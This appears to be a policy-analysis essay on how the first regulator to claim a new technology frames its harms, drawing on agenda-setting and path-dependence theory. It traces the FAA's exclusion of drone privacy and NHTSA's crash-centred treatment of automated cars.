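# How the first regulator to claim a technology shapes which harms get addressed

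## Why a first regulator's view of harm might last

Legislatures can take years to write a statute for a new technology, so an existing agency usually regulates it first under a law it already enforces. The agency then treats the injuries covered by that law as the ones that matter, even if the technology can harm people in other ways.

A small drone with a camera, for example, can fly into the path of an aircraft or hover outside a bedroom window and film. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airspace, claimed drones as a kind of aircraft. Its rules address collisions but not filming, so people who objected to the filming had to take their complaints elsewhere.

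Which agency regulates a technology first hardly matters if courts, legislatures and other agencies soon address the harms it leaves out. Otherwise, whoever assigns a new technology to an agency also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which injuries will go uncounted for a long time. The question of whether such omissions last also arises for automated cars, social media and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The companies and government bodies that took charge of frontier AI early have focused mainly on catastrophe.

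### How an agency claims a technology

An agency's mandate is the task and powers that a law gives it, including the harms it may act on. Its jurisdiction is the set of firms, products and conduct it may legally regulate. An agency may have jurisdiction over a drone and its operator but no mandate concerning what the camera records. A framing of harm is a description of what is wrong with a technology, and it determines which injuries count and which evidence people collect. An excluded harm is an injury that the first regulator declared outside its task or treated that way. A venue is a body where people can take up a problem, such as an agency, a court, a state legislature or Congress.

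A regulator's claim to a technology starts with a definition in an old statute. The agency's lawyers read a word such as "aircraft" or "motor vehicle" and conclude that it covers the new object. The agency then asserts jurisdiction through a policy statement, an enforcement action or a proposed rule. Sometimes the new subject is far from what the statute was written to address. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 as part of a campaign against business trusts, and a later amendment let the agency also act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) describes how the commission turned to consumer privacy as the commercial internet grew in the late 1990s and used that phrase to become the country's leading privacy regulator.

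Once the agency has jurisdiction, it defines harm according to its mandate, without anyone having to decide that it should. An aviation agency, for example, employs people who understand airspace and has forms for pilots to report near misses. When drones arrive, the agency uses the same staff and forms, so privacy harms can go unrecorded even if nobody there thinks privacy is unimportant.

### Three accounts of persistence

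*The Culture of Public Problems* (Gusfield, 1981), a sociological study of drunk driving, helps explain why a first regulator's framing of harm might outlast the circumstances that produced it. The book introduced the idea that some groups "own" a public problem, meaning that they have the power to create and influence its public definition. Ownership matters because views about what causes a problem (causal responsibility) shape views about who is obliged to address it (political responsibility). A group whose account of the cause is accepted has therefore largely settled who must act and who may stay out of it.

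In the case of drunk driving, the accepted cause was the driver who drank. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of Gusfield's book, describes this as a "drama of individualism" built around the killer drunk, which blamed crashes on the moral failings of motorists and left out social institutions and physical environments. The same deaths could also be blamed on a car that crushes its occupants or a bar that no bus serves. But researchers measured blood alcohol and counted the crashes in which alcohol was present, so their figures confirmed that alcohol was the problem. Gusfield did not deny that drink causes crashes, but a framing can identify a real harm and still leave others unmeasured.

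If this mechanism applies to a first regulator, the agency's definition of the problem directs what evidence it collects, and that evidence then supports the definition. An excluded harm should then stay poorly documented for as long as the agency controls the problem, and officials will cite the poor documentation as a reason to keep excluding it. This changes when another group gains enough authority to redefine the problem. Gusfield's evidence is his interpretation of a single problem, and a determined reader could make almost any history fit it. The prediction about poor documentation is firmer because one can check what an agency counted.

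Ownership by itself does not explain why the owner would ever lose. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for what became a well-known book on American policymaking, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) ask how powerful economic interests come to be defeated. They focus on policy monopolies, in which a small circle of officials and interest groups controls both the institution that handles an issue and the public's image of it. Such monopolies form in periods of enthusiasm. In 1955 Americans expected atomic power to be "too cheap to meter", and the industry built institutions to suit itself with the government's help. Two years later the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that it could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed pesticide from the air over nearly the whole South.

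Both arrangements lasted for years and then broke down. Within two decades the public thought of nuclear power as dangerous and of pesticides as a cause of cancer. Baumgartner and Jones hold that every policy generates competing images, that public attention tends to settle on one of them at a time, and that different venues can be receptive to different images at the same moment. The losers in one venue therefore look for another that is more receptive to their description of the problem. If they find one, the new venue draws attention to the new image, and the attention brings in more participants. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) calls the result "subsystem collapse", a change of organisation that lets interests unfriendly to the industry intrude on policy in critical ways. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010), the second edition of their book, calls the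 earlier stability an "illusion of equilibrium".

This account implies a long quiet period and then a fast reversal, with a change of venue around the time of the reversal. Baumgartner and Jones drew on broader evidence than Gusfield, following eight issues over the twentieth century, including auto safety and air transportation, through press coverage, congressional records, directories of associations and regulatory data. Their result may not fully apply to a first regulator, because the policy monopolies in their leading cases served an industry, whereas an agency concerned only with crashes may be hostile to the firms it regulates. The study may also make collapse look more common than it is, because all eight issues drew wide attention at some point, and a harm that no venue ever took up would not be in such a sample.

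The third account is path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term to mean that each step along a path makes the next step along the same path more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He objects to the looser use of the term to mean that history matters. He illustrates the stricter sense with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the first ball is red, and rises to three quarters if the second is red too. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw shifts the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Almost any final mix is possible at the outset, but the proportion settles over time,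 and the early draws influence it most.

Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which real processes behave like the urn, and all four have a fairly obvious counterpart in a regulatory agency, though the application here goes beyond his own examples:

- Set-up costs are high. An agency that has already hired flight inspectors and built an incident database can issue another flight rule far more cheaply than a first rule on privacy.
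- People learn by doing. Agency staff, and the compliance officers of the firms they regulate, get better at the rules they have.
- Participants coordinate. Manufacturers, insurers and standards bodies arrange their own work around the existing rules, and a change would oblige all of them to move together.
- Expectations adapt. Advocates who expect a refusal stop filing complaints, and the agency, seeing few complaints, concludes that there is little demand.

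In Pierson's view, politics has less protection than markets against being stuck with a bad choice. A poor regulator doesn't lose its customers to a rival agency. Officials often cannot tell which part of a complicated system has failed, and they tend to absorb information that confirms their views and filter out the rest, which is similar to Gusfield's loop but arises differently. Officials who change course also face the difficulties now, while their successors get the benefits. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on a Social Security problem that would belong to "some other guy" in 2010. The people who design agencies also often make them hard to change on purpose, because they fear that opponents will one day run them.

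These accounts do not imply that the first choice is permanent. Pierson describes what follows as "bounded change", which continues until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that kept the path in place. Baumgartner and Jones differ from him, at least in emphasis. If costs hold a framing in place, a scandal in the twentieth year should achieve less than the same scandal in the second, and reform should mostly add to the first agency's existing programme. But if the framing depends on a monopoly over image and venue, the whole arrangement may collapse in the twentieth year. Gusfield's account is compatible with either pattern, since ownership can change hands slowly or all at once.

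Path dependence is also a limited source of advice. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it matters only where people could have chosen better with what they knew at the time, because otherwise the mistake was unavoidable. Pierson accepts this as a reasonable test for policymakers but rejects it for explaining how things came about. Both purposes matter here. An excluded harm that nobody could have foreseen may help explain a technology's history, but it offers little guidance for designing a new agency.

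### Rival explanations

The statute, rather than the order of arrival, may explain which harms an agency addresses, in which case all three accounts would be beside the point. On this view, the FAA leaves out bedroom windows because Congress gave it a law about flight, and it would have left them out even if it had been the fifth agency to arrive. This explanation is strong for agencies with narrow mandates but weaker for the FTC, whose law is so broad that Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined. Solow-Niederman argues that the commission pursues only part of what it lawfully could, and that social norms, norms within the agency, the courts, and Congress determine which part. If that is right, a statute limits what an agency may do but still leaves it considerable discretion, and habits formed early could well decide how much of that discretion the agency uses.

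However, the law can override a regulator's earlier claim. Narechania's *Agency Boundaries and Network Neutrality* describes a contest over broadband between the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting. The FCC was considering rules to stop internet providers from discriminating among the traffic they carry, possibly by classifying the providers as common carriers, the category for telephone companies. The FTC's statute exempts common carriers, so the FTC warned that the change would reduce its power to punish unfair conduct by the same firms. Some of its commissioners also argued that the FTC was better placed to handle the matter. The White House backed the FCC, which issued its rules in 2015. The providers' new legal category meant that the FTC lost some of its authority over them for a time.

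The episode is evidence against a simple rule that the first agency to regulate a technology keeps jurisdiction over it. It also shows why jurisdiction is worth contesting. Narechania points out that choosing the agency also meant choosing between communications regulation and the general principles of antitrust law, and he thinks modern antitrust is poorly suited to the harms that the neutrality rules addressed. The choice therefore affected what would count as an injury, even though the providers' conduct was the same.

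Another possibility is that the first regulator arrives first because its harm is the easiest to see. A collision leaves wreckage and happens at a known time, while a person filmed through a window may never find out. The visibility of the harm would then explain both why the agency moved early and why its framing lasted, and moving early would not itself have made the framing last. Pierson warns against a related mistake, which is to assume that an institution exists because it serves some useful function without checking its history. Here, that means checking whether people had described the excluded harm, with evidence, when the agency made its claim. Baumgartner and Jones did something similar when they gathered "reality checks", separate data on the underlying social or economic problem, to compare with the record of how much attention it received. If a framing holds steady while the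 measured harm outside it grows, its persistence is hard to explain by visibility alone.

The least worrying explanation is that other bodies handle the harm the first regulator excludes, so nothing is lost. American government has many such bodies, and dividing the work among them might be sensible. Narechania describes a case where this seems to have worked. Mobile phone companies had been adding unauthorised charges to customers' bills, a practice known as cramming, and in October 2014 AT&T agreed to pay $105 million in a joint settlement with the FTC, the FCC, all fifty states and the District of Columbia. But a false charge on a bill has a dollar value and a paper trail, and it fell within the mandate of both federal agencies from the start. An excluded harm may have none of these advantages. For the explanation to hold, a second agency must have jurisdiction over the same firms, a way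 to obtain evidence and a worthwhile remedy, and it must act before the damage is widespread.

### Four questions for each case

To choose among these explanations one needs the same facts about each technology:

1. Who claimed the technology, and under what power?
2. Which harms did that body exclude, and did it exclude them openly or by silence?
3. Where did the excluded harms go?
4. What later moved the boundary, if anything did?

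The clearest counterexample to persistence would be a first regulator that took up the excluded harm within a few years, under an unchanged statute, once somebody brought it evidence. A second venue that dealt with the harm promptly and bound the same firms would be nearly as strong a counterexample, because the first framing would then have made very little difference to the injured people.

Other findings would fit the pattern but point to different explanations. If the boundary moved only when a legislature rewrote the mandate, and moved immediately when it did, the statute would explain the pattern. If the boundary moved when a harm became visible, whether early or late, it would matter little which regulator came first. If the original arrangement became harder to abandon over time, reforms would fail late even though similar ones had been feasible early, or the agency would keep treating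 a new mandate as secondary. A sudden reversal after opponents took the issue to a new venue would support Baumgartner and Jones's explanation.

Four technologies are too few to settle this with any precision. Pierson concedes that having many variables and few cases is a serious problem for arguments about path dependence, and recommends studying the intermediate stages of each process as well as its outcome. For a regulator, most of those stages can be traced through written records, including notices where the agency says what lies outside its task, complaints it turned away, and the dates when another body first acted.

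## Drones: the aviation regulator and privacy

No other agency competed with the FAA to regulate drones. Federal law already put the agency in charge of the navigable airspace. In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress required the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to plan how to "safely accelerate" the integration of civil drones into that airspace. The Act also required a rule for small drones and allowed low-risk flights to begin before the plan and the rule were finished, but it did not address privacy.

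The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, objected almost at once. In early 2012 it petitioned the FAA to write privacy rules before commercial drones came into use, and more than 100 organisations, experts and advocates joined it, according to EPIC's history of the dispute. The petitioners described the privacy harm before the agency wrote its rule for small drones, which is evidence against the idea that the FAA left privacy out because nobody could yet see the problem. But hardly any commercial drones were flying, so the petitioners were mostly predicting harm and could point to few actual cases.

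The FAA replied on 26 November 2014, nearly three years later. It dismissed the petition and wrote that the privacy implications of drones "did not raise an immediate safety concern". The phrase comes from the FAA's regulation on petitions, which tells staff to weigh how immediate the safety or security concern is and lets them dismiss a petition that may have merit but raises no immediate safety concern. A complaint about another kind of harm can therefore fail at this first step, however good its evidence is. The FAA added that it had begun work on a rule for small drones and would consider EPIC's arguments there. Three months later it published the proposed rule and declared privacy beyond the rule's scope.

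### The FAA's reasons for leaving privacy out

The final rule, known as Part 107 after its place in the federal aviation regulations, appeared on 28 June 2016. It lets people fly drones under 55 pounds for work without an individual exemption. The pilot must hold a certificate, keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight or twilight and, with limited exceptions, stay below 400 feet.

About 180 comments on the proposal raised privacy, and the commenters disagreed about what to do. EPIC and an association of state agriculture departments wanted privacy provisions in the rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, preferred a later rule limiting what operators collect and keep. The Colorado Cattlemen's Association disliked drones crossing private land without permission but accepted that the FAA had no authority over privacy. The Professional Photographers of America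 thought existing law dealt with privacy.

In the preamble to its drone rule, the FAA (2016) said its mission is to provide a safe and efficient aerospace system and "does not include regulating privacy". It conceded that drones may threaten privacy, but attributed the threat to equipment that does not affect flight safety. News helicopters and survey planes had long carried cameras, and the FAA had never regulated those cameras to protect privacy.

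EPIC argued that the comprehensive plan Congress had ordered had to address privacy. The FAA answered that Congress had specified what the plan must contain, that these items concerned safety and efficiency, and that none of the Act's drone provisions mentioned privacy. It argued that reading a privacy mandate into them would greatly expand its authority as a safety agency.

EPIC could also cite a precedent that was awkward for the FAA. Congress had ordered the agency to set up drone test sites, and the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Test Site Program* (2013) announced privacy requirements for them. Each site's operator had to publish a privacy policy covering all its activities and obey the privacy laws that applied to it. This suggested that the FAA could do something similar everywhere else. The FAA replied that it had imposed the requirements as contract terms, under a statute that lets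 the head of the agency sign contracts on such terms as he or she considers appropriate. It said that its power to make rules extends only to safety, and "neither mandates nor permits" regulations to protect the privacy of third parties from one another. The contract terms were light in any case, since the FAA did not specify what a privacy policy should contain and expected the public bodies that ran the sites, along with their state and local overseers, to enforce it.

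The FAA supported its claim that privacy rules would be "overreaching" by citing *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that the commission's mandate to regulate power companies in the "public interest" did not authorise it to ban job discrimination by those companies. But it also held that the commission could consider discrimination where it raised customers' costs, because ensuring fair rates was part of its job. An agency may therefore be able to consider a harm outside its remit when that harm affects something it does regulate.

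EPIC argued along these lines that a rule that ignores privacy will create safety risks, because people who fear that a drone is filming them will try to stop it, perhaps with technology that makes the pilot lose control. The FAA answered that people behave unsafely for many reasons and that its rule already prohibited unsafe operation whatever the motive. Later events gave EPIC's prediction some support. As EPIC's *APA Comments* (2025) point out, the FAA itself reported in 2021 that drone operators had described assaults and threats during flights, including some threats with firearms. EPIC also cites news reports of homeowners, firefighters and a sports crowd attacking drones. These reports do not prove that fear of filming was the motive in each case.

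The FAA's reading of its powers was reasonable, and it did not apply only to privacy. In the same preamble, the agency declined to require liability insurance because its statutes gave it no power to do so. But the statutes leave some room for argument. The test in the 2012 Act was whether drones would create a "hazard" to users of the airspace or to the public, a word that EPIC thought the agency had read too narrowly. Under an older provision, the FAA must write air traffic rules for purposes that include "protecting individuals and property on the ground". EPIC twice asked the courts to decide whether either phrase could support a privacy rule.

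### Two lawsuits that never reached the merits

EPIC first sued on 31 March 2015, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, 125 days after the FAA's letter. The law allows 60 days to challenge an FAA order unless there are reasonable grounds for delay. EPIC said the letter had misled it, because the FAA had dismissed the petition while promising to consider EPIC's arguments in the coming rule. According to the case summary in Midpage's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the court held in May 2016 that the letter was plainly a dismissal and that EPIC should have filed in time to protect itself. Alternatively, EPIC argued that the proposed rule of February 2015 was the real refusal. The court rejected this challenge as premature because a proposed rule is not a final decision.

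The final rule came out the following month, and EPIC sued again, this time within the deadline. The court dismissed the second case in June 2018 for lack of standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that was caused by what is being challenged, and that a court ruling could redress.

EPIC had submitted sworn statements from two members of its advisory board, one in Florida and one in the Boston area, who feared a loss of privacy from drones tested near them. Writing for the court in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Sentelle (2018) explained that the statements relied heavily on delivery drones, which the rule appeared largely to exclude, and on autonomous drones that EPIC had not shown to be flying under it. The court found the remaining general claim, that more drones would mean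 more surveillance, too speculative. The two members would be injured only if the rule increased drone flights in Boston or Tampa, the drones carried cameras or sensors, someone recorded the data, and the recording invaded the members' privacy in a way the law recognises.

EPIC also claimed standing as an organisation, but it offered no sworn evidence of harm to its own work, even though the court had reminded it to do so. Better evidence might have changed the result. Sentelle contrasted the case with one from 2015, in which People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals established standing to challenge the Agriculture Department's failure to write welfare rules for birds. Its sworn declarations showed that it relied on inspection reports and complaint procedures that the department provided for other animals but not for birds. That precedent is less helpful to critics of a new technology's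 first regulator, which may have no such procedures to point to. The FAA had no programme for complaints about filming, so EPIC could not show that the agency had excluded drones from one.

The decision matters to anyone harmed by what a rule omits because, as the court noted, standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people whom a rule does not regulate. A drone company that dislikes an altitude limit can show what the limit costs it. A person who wants a limit on filming must predict, within 60 days of the rule's publication, that a drone flying under that rule will film her. If she waits until one does, the deadline has usually passed, and the court may decide that the operator, not the agency, injured her. Courts sometimes hear a late challenge when an agency applies an old rule to someone, but an agency never applies a limit that the rule leaves out. She can file a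 new petition and sue promptly if the FAA refuses it, but that petition goes back to staff who ask whether it raises an immediate safety concern.

### Where the privacy complaints went

The FAA had referred people with privacy complaints elsewhere, including to the Commerce Department. In February 2015 President Obama had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce office that advises on communications policy, to bring companies, advocates and others together to agree on privacy practices for drones. The FAA took part to offer its knowledge of aviation safety. In its privacy assessment for Part 107 (FAA, 2016), the agency said that public fears of surveillance were beyond the scope of the rule and referred readers to this process.

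The group published voluntary best practices in May 2016. It recommended that operators tell people about planned flights where practical, avoid deliberately recording people who reasonably expect privacy unless there is a compelling need, and limit how long they keep personal data. The office that convened the group has no power to enforce these practices. When Part 107 came out a month later, the FAA said in a press release that the rule did not specifically deal with privacy, and it encouraged pilots to check state and local law before gathering information about people (FAA, 2016).

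An earlier version of the 2018 bill renewing the FAA's authority contained privacy protections proposed by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Peter Welch. EPIC objected that the version that passed required a report on surveillance risks but set no baseline safeguards. The Act did give the FTC a role by making a commercial drone operator's violation of its own privacy policy an unfair and deceptive practice, which the FTC can punish. However, Congress only urged operators to have a privacy policy, so the provision did not cover operators without one.

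State legislatures were more active. At least 38 considered drone bills in 2017, according to a count that EPIC cites. Some states had already given people rights against operators. Florida lets people sue over drone surveillance of private property if they reasonably expected privacy there and did not consent in writing. California extended its privacy law to people who enter the airspace above someone's land to record private activity there. Nevada allows a landowner to sue for trespass over a flight below 250 feet, but only if the drone has flown over the property at least once before and the landowner has told its operator to stay away.

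The FAA was partly right that state law could provide recourse, but the protection varies by state, and a person has to identify the operator before suing. EPIC argued in 2025 that neither state nor federal privacy laws could serve as a backstop against drone surveillance. This criticism seems too harsh for Florida's law, but it is fairer for the general consumer privacy laws that about 20 states have passed. EPIC faults those laws for relying on notice and consent, and a person walking under a drone has rarely received a notice or agreed to anything.

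Federal law can displace state and local law, which is called preemption, so cities have less freedom to regulate drones than states' general privacy laws might suggest. The FAA left preemption out of Part 107 and said that it depended on the facts of each case. One such case arose in Newton, Massachusetts, a Boston suburb whose council had taken up drones mainly to protect residents' privacy. Its December 2016 ordinance required owners to register drones with the city and banned flights beyond the operator's sight, flights below 400 feet over private property without the landowner's permission, and flights over city property without the city's permission. Michael Singer, a resident and certified drone pilot, sued.

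In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal trial court struck down the four provisions that Singer had challenged. The FAA required small drones to stay below 400 feet, and Newton had banned flying them without permission below 400 feet over private land and at any height over city land, so operators could hardly fly anywhere in the city without permission. The court held that this defeated Congress's aim of bringing drones into the airspace. It also held that registration belonged to the FAA and that Newton's line-of-sight rule conflicted with the federal one. But the court did not accept that federal law barred cities from regulating drones altogether. The rest of the ordinance, which Singer had not challenged, stayed in force, including a ban on recording people in places where they reasonably expect privacy.

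The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows the difficulty cities face. A city can fairly easily enforce a ban on certain flights, since anyone can see a drone over a garden, but that is the kind of rule most likely to conflict with federal law. Banning certain recordings is legally safer but harder to enforce, because nobody on the ground can tell whether the camera is on. Although the FAA had declined to regulate filming, its authority over flight removed the simplest way for cities to prevent it.

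### Remote ID and the privacy of operators

The difficulty of identifying drone operators eventually led to a federal rule, though more for safety and security reasons than for privacy. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop ways to identify drones and their owners from a distance. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually called the Remote ID rule, requires most drones to broadcast a radio signal from take-off until shutdown. The signal includes the drone's serial number, position, height and speed, and usually the position of the control station, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone and app can locate the pilot.

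Since 2015, EPIC had been asking for a similar rule that would make drones broadcast their owners' names and contact details. It later asked that they broadcast their surveillance capabilities too. Under the final rule, drones broadcast neither. A person who notices a drone outside her window can learn its serial number but not whose it is, because only the FAA can match the number to its registration records. The appeals court later said that the FAA may disclose the match to police when this is necessary and relevant to the FAA's own enforcement work. On that description, an officer investigating a drone that filmed someone without breaking any flight rule might not get the name. When the FAA proposed the rule, it listed "unlawful invasion of privacy" among the crimes that drones make possible, alongside smuggling and sabotage, but the system it built is most useful for enforcing aviation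 law.

Drone pilots now had a privacy complaint of their own. Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who flew drones as a hobby, and his shop, RaceDayQuads, argued that the rule amounted to constant government tracking without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Because they wanted the whole rule struck down, they had to show that it was unconstitutional in every application.

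The court rejected the challenge in July 2022 in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, often called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*. Writing for the court, Pillard (2022) found it "hard to see what could be private about flying a drone" outdoors. The rule required people to install a transmitter but did not authorise the police to monitor it. Recreational pilots flew only about seven times a month, for 94 minutes in total, and Brennan himself estimated that the signal carried roughly a mile. It therefore revealed far less than the mobile phone records the Supreme Court had protected in an earlier case. The FAA had also dropped its original plan for private companies to log the signals over the internet and store them for later access. The court left open the possibility that a pilot could challenge a particular use of the data, such as prolonged tracking or intrusion into a home.

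Brennan lost, but unlike EPIC he got a ruling on whether the rule violated his privacy, because it governed his drones. The court declined to consider his speculation about how officials might misuse the data in future, on grounds much like those in EPIC's case, so it was not applying a looser standard to pilots. But a regulated person can usually point to something the rule makes him do. In the dispute over drones and privacy, the courts have therefore ruled on how the FAA treats drone pilots but not on how it treats the people under the drones.

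### Noise as a comparison within the same agency

Noise allows a fairly direct test of whether the FAA ignores privacy because of its statute or its habits. A loud aircraft, like one with a camera, can fly safely while bothering the people below. But in 1968 Congress amended the FAA's governing law to require the agency to set standards for measuring aircraft noise and rules for controlling it. The FAA issued its first noise standards, Part 36, the next year.

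Those standards now reach some drones. When the company Matternet sought certification for its M2 delivery drone, the FAA had no suitable noise test, so it proposed one in August 2021. The FAA's *Noise Certification Standards* (2022) made the test final about a year later, for that model only. The FAA also considers noise when it approves a company's delivery flights, because a separate law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of such decisions. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* explains the process, and the agency's reviews estimate how much noise the flights will bring to nearby homes. The FAA thus examines drone noise routinely, although it told EPIC that privacy was outside its task.

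The FAA declined to regulate what drones' cameras record, but it did assess how drones look from the ground, because its environmental procedures cover visual effects. One commenter on Part 107 complained that the sight of a drone spoils a natural view. The FAA considered the complaint and concluded that small drones would not cause significant visual effects, partly because most could fly for only 30 minutes or less.

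This supports the view that the statute matters more than the order in which agencies arrive. The FAA began as a safety agency, but it wrote noise standards within about a year of Congress telling it to deal with noise in 1968. However, Congress may have acted because the harm was so easy to demonstrate. Noise affected whole neighbourhoods around airports, and anyone with a meter could record it. Filming from the air is much harder to document. A new mandate also does not guarantee close attention. The FAA did not require noise tests for drones flying under Part 107, because they needed no airworthiness certificate, and it has acknowledged that it lacks enough data on the noise of most drone models. More than half a century after Congress added noise to its task, the agency was still collecting basic measurements for drones, which fits Pierson's point about set-up costs.

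Adding a harm to a federal agency's mandate can also prevent states and cities from regulating it. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a California city's night-time ban on jet take-offs because federal regulation of aircraft noise pre-empted it. If Congress gave the FAA power over drone privacy, state laws like Florida's could face similar challenges unless Congress expressly protected them.

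### The proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA's largest drone rule since Part 107, proposed in August 2025 as Part 108, again treats privacy differently from noise. Deliveries and long inspections are hard to run if the pilot must always see the drone, and the FAA has mostly allowed flights beyond the pilot's sight through individual waivers and exemptions. Part 108 would make these flights routine for purposes including package delivery, farming, aerial surveying and recreation. It would rely on private companies to keep drones from colliding with one another.

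The proposal formally addresses noise. It would amend Part 36, and the official record lists "Noise control" among the rule's subjects (FAA, 2025). According to PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*, an automated summary of the proposal, manufacturers would have to meet noise requirements as part of getting their drones accepted as airworthy. The list of subjects has no entry for privacy. The FAA (2025) published a privacy assessment with the proposal, but because the rule would collect information from people who deal with the agency. The assessment for Part 107 similarly focused on pilots' personal details.

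To protect people on the ground, EPIC wanted each operator to publish a privacy assessment before receiving permission to fly. The assessment would describe the drone's sensors, the data it would collect and who would have access to them. Operators would have to collect only what the flight required, so a drone inspecting a railway might block out the gardens beside the track. EPIC also objected that the proposal did not provide for local input and set no apparent limit on what the private traffic companies could do with flight data. It urged the FAA to let communities restrict or ban drone flights, and to ask Congress for authority if necessary. On data collection, EPIC was more careful than in 2012, asking the FAA to act "to the extent of its authorities" and to urge Congress to legislate.

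The agency's later steps suggest that these requests have not changed its priorities. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the public comment period through its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but it asked only about right of way and the electronic signals that help aircraft detect one another. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), which sets goals for 2026 to 2030, proposes specialised drone inspectors and greater use of artificial intelligence in safety analysis. It mentions neither privacy nor noise, so although the FAA's procedures still cover noise, addressing it is not one of the agency's stated goals for drones.

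The final version of Part 108 has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. A last-minute privacy requirement for operators is unlikely, because courts expect a final rule to follow logically from the proposal the public commented on. The FAA would probably have to propose broad limits on filming before adding them.

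## Automated cars: the road safety regulator and harms other than crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, could claim automated cars without much argument, because a car that drives itself is still a motor vehicle. Under federal law, NHTSA had long overseen ordinary cars while the states oversaw their drivers. Driving software fits both categories, because it is part of the vehicle but does the driving that states test people on before licensing them. In the early 2020s, a driverless car could therefore stop in front of a fire engine without hitting it and break no rule that NHTSA enforced.

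### The 1966 Act and the crash as the unit of harm

NHTSA's powers over vehicles come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, whose stated purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. The Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition also covers "nonoperational safety", which would include the risk of a parked car catching fire, but its main terms refer to accidents. If a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient dies of a heart attack as a result, that death is arguably not a traffic accident death.

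The Act itself changed how crashes were framed. Officials had mostly blamed drivers, until critics such as the lawyer Ralph Nader persuaded Congress that manufacturers should also build cars that protect the people inside. Gusfield thought the focus on drunk drivers had obscured explanations such as car design. Judged by lives saved, the change worked well. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) cites an NHTSA estimate that federal vehicle standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. More than 39,000 people still died on US roads in 2024, so an agency that concentrates on crashes still has a lot of work to do.

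NHTSA writes safety standards for features such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. A standard must meet a need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable and use objective terms, so that a manufacturer can test a car and know whether it passes. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. If the agency later finds that a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, it can require a recall. The states license drivers, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements. If a federal standard already covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical.

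No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. A company can put a driverless car on the road without NHTSA's approval if the car meets the standards for ordinary vehicles. Most driverless fleets have met those standards by keeping the steering wheel and pedals, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA therefore controls these cars mainly through its power to find a defect after something goes wrong. That power depends on what the agency hears about, and its systems for collecting information mostly detect crashes.

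### Privacy and ethics in the 2016 and 2017 policies

NHTSA's first comprehensive guidance on automated cars, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016, covered more than crashes. The agency asked companies to explain how they handled fifteen topics. Most concerned the car's ability to drive and to protect people in a collision, but the list also included privacy and ethical considerations. NHTSA wanted companies to tell people what data their cars collected, offer them choices about it and keep no more than necessary. It also raised ethical conflicts among safety, mobility and obeying the law, such as whether a car may cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle.

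In September 2017, under a new administration, the Transportation Department replaced this policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which covered twelve topics. The new document dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It also shortened "data recording and sharing" to "data recording", which mainly concerned reconstructing crashes. NHTSA said the dropped subjects still mattered and needed more discussion.

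The statute had not changed between the two documents, so it cannot explain why privacy and ethics disappeared from the second. Both policies were voluntary, and NHTSA evidently felt able to ask about privacy in 2016 even if it could not have ordered anyone to protect it. The FAA had similarly required privacy policies at its drone test sites. Both agencies had some freedom to ask about an excluded harm, but neither turned its request into a rule.

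The omission probably had modest practical effects. The 2017 guidance invited companies to publish safety self-assessments covering the twelve topics, and the Congressional Research Service counted 33 companies that had submitted one by mid-2025. A company could follow the federal template exactly without discussing its passengers' data, though it was free to add the subject. The two policies agreed on emergency services. Both told companies that their cars should be able to handle emergency vehicles and police directing traffic, where these affected safe driving. NHTSA had anticipated the problem that later arose in San Francisco, but it treated the problem as a matter of driving skill.

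### What companies must report

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver assistance systems if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Before then, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them.

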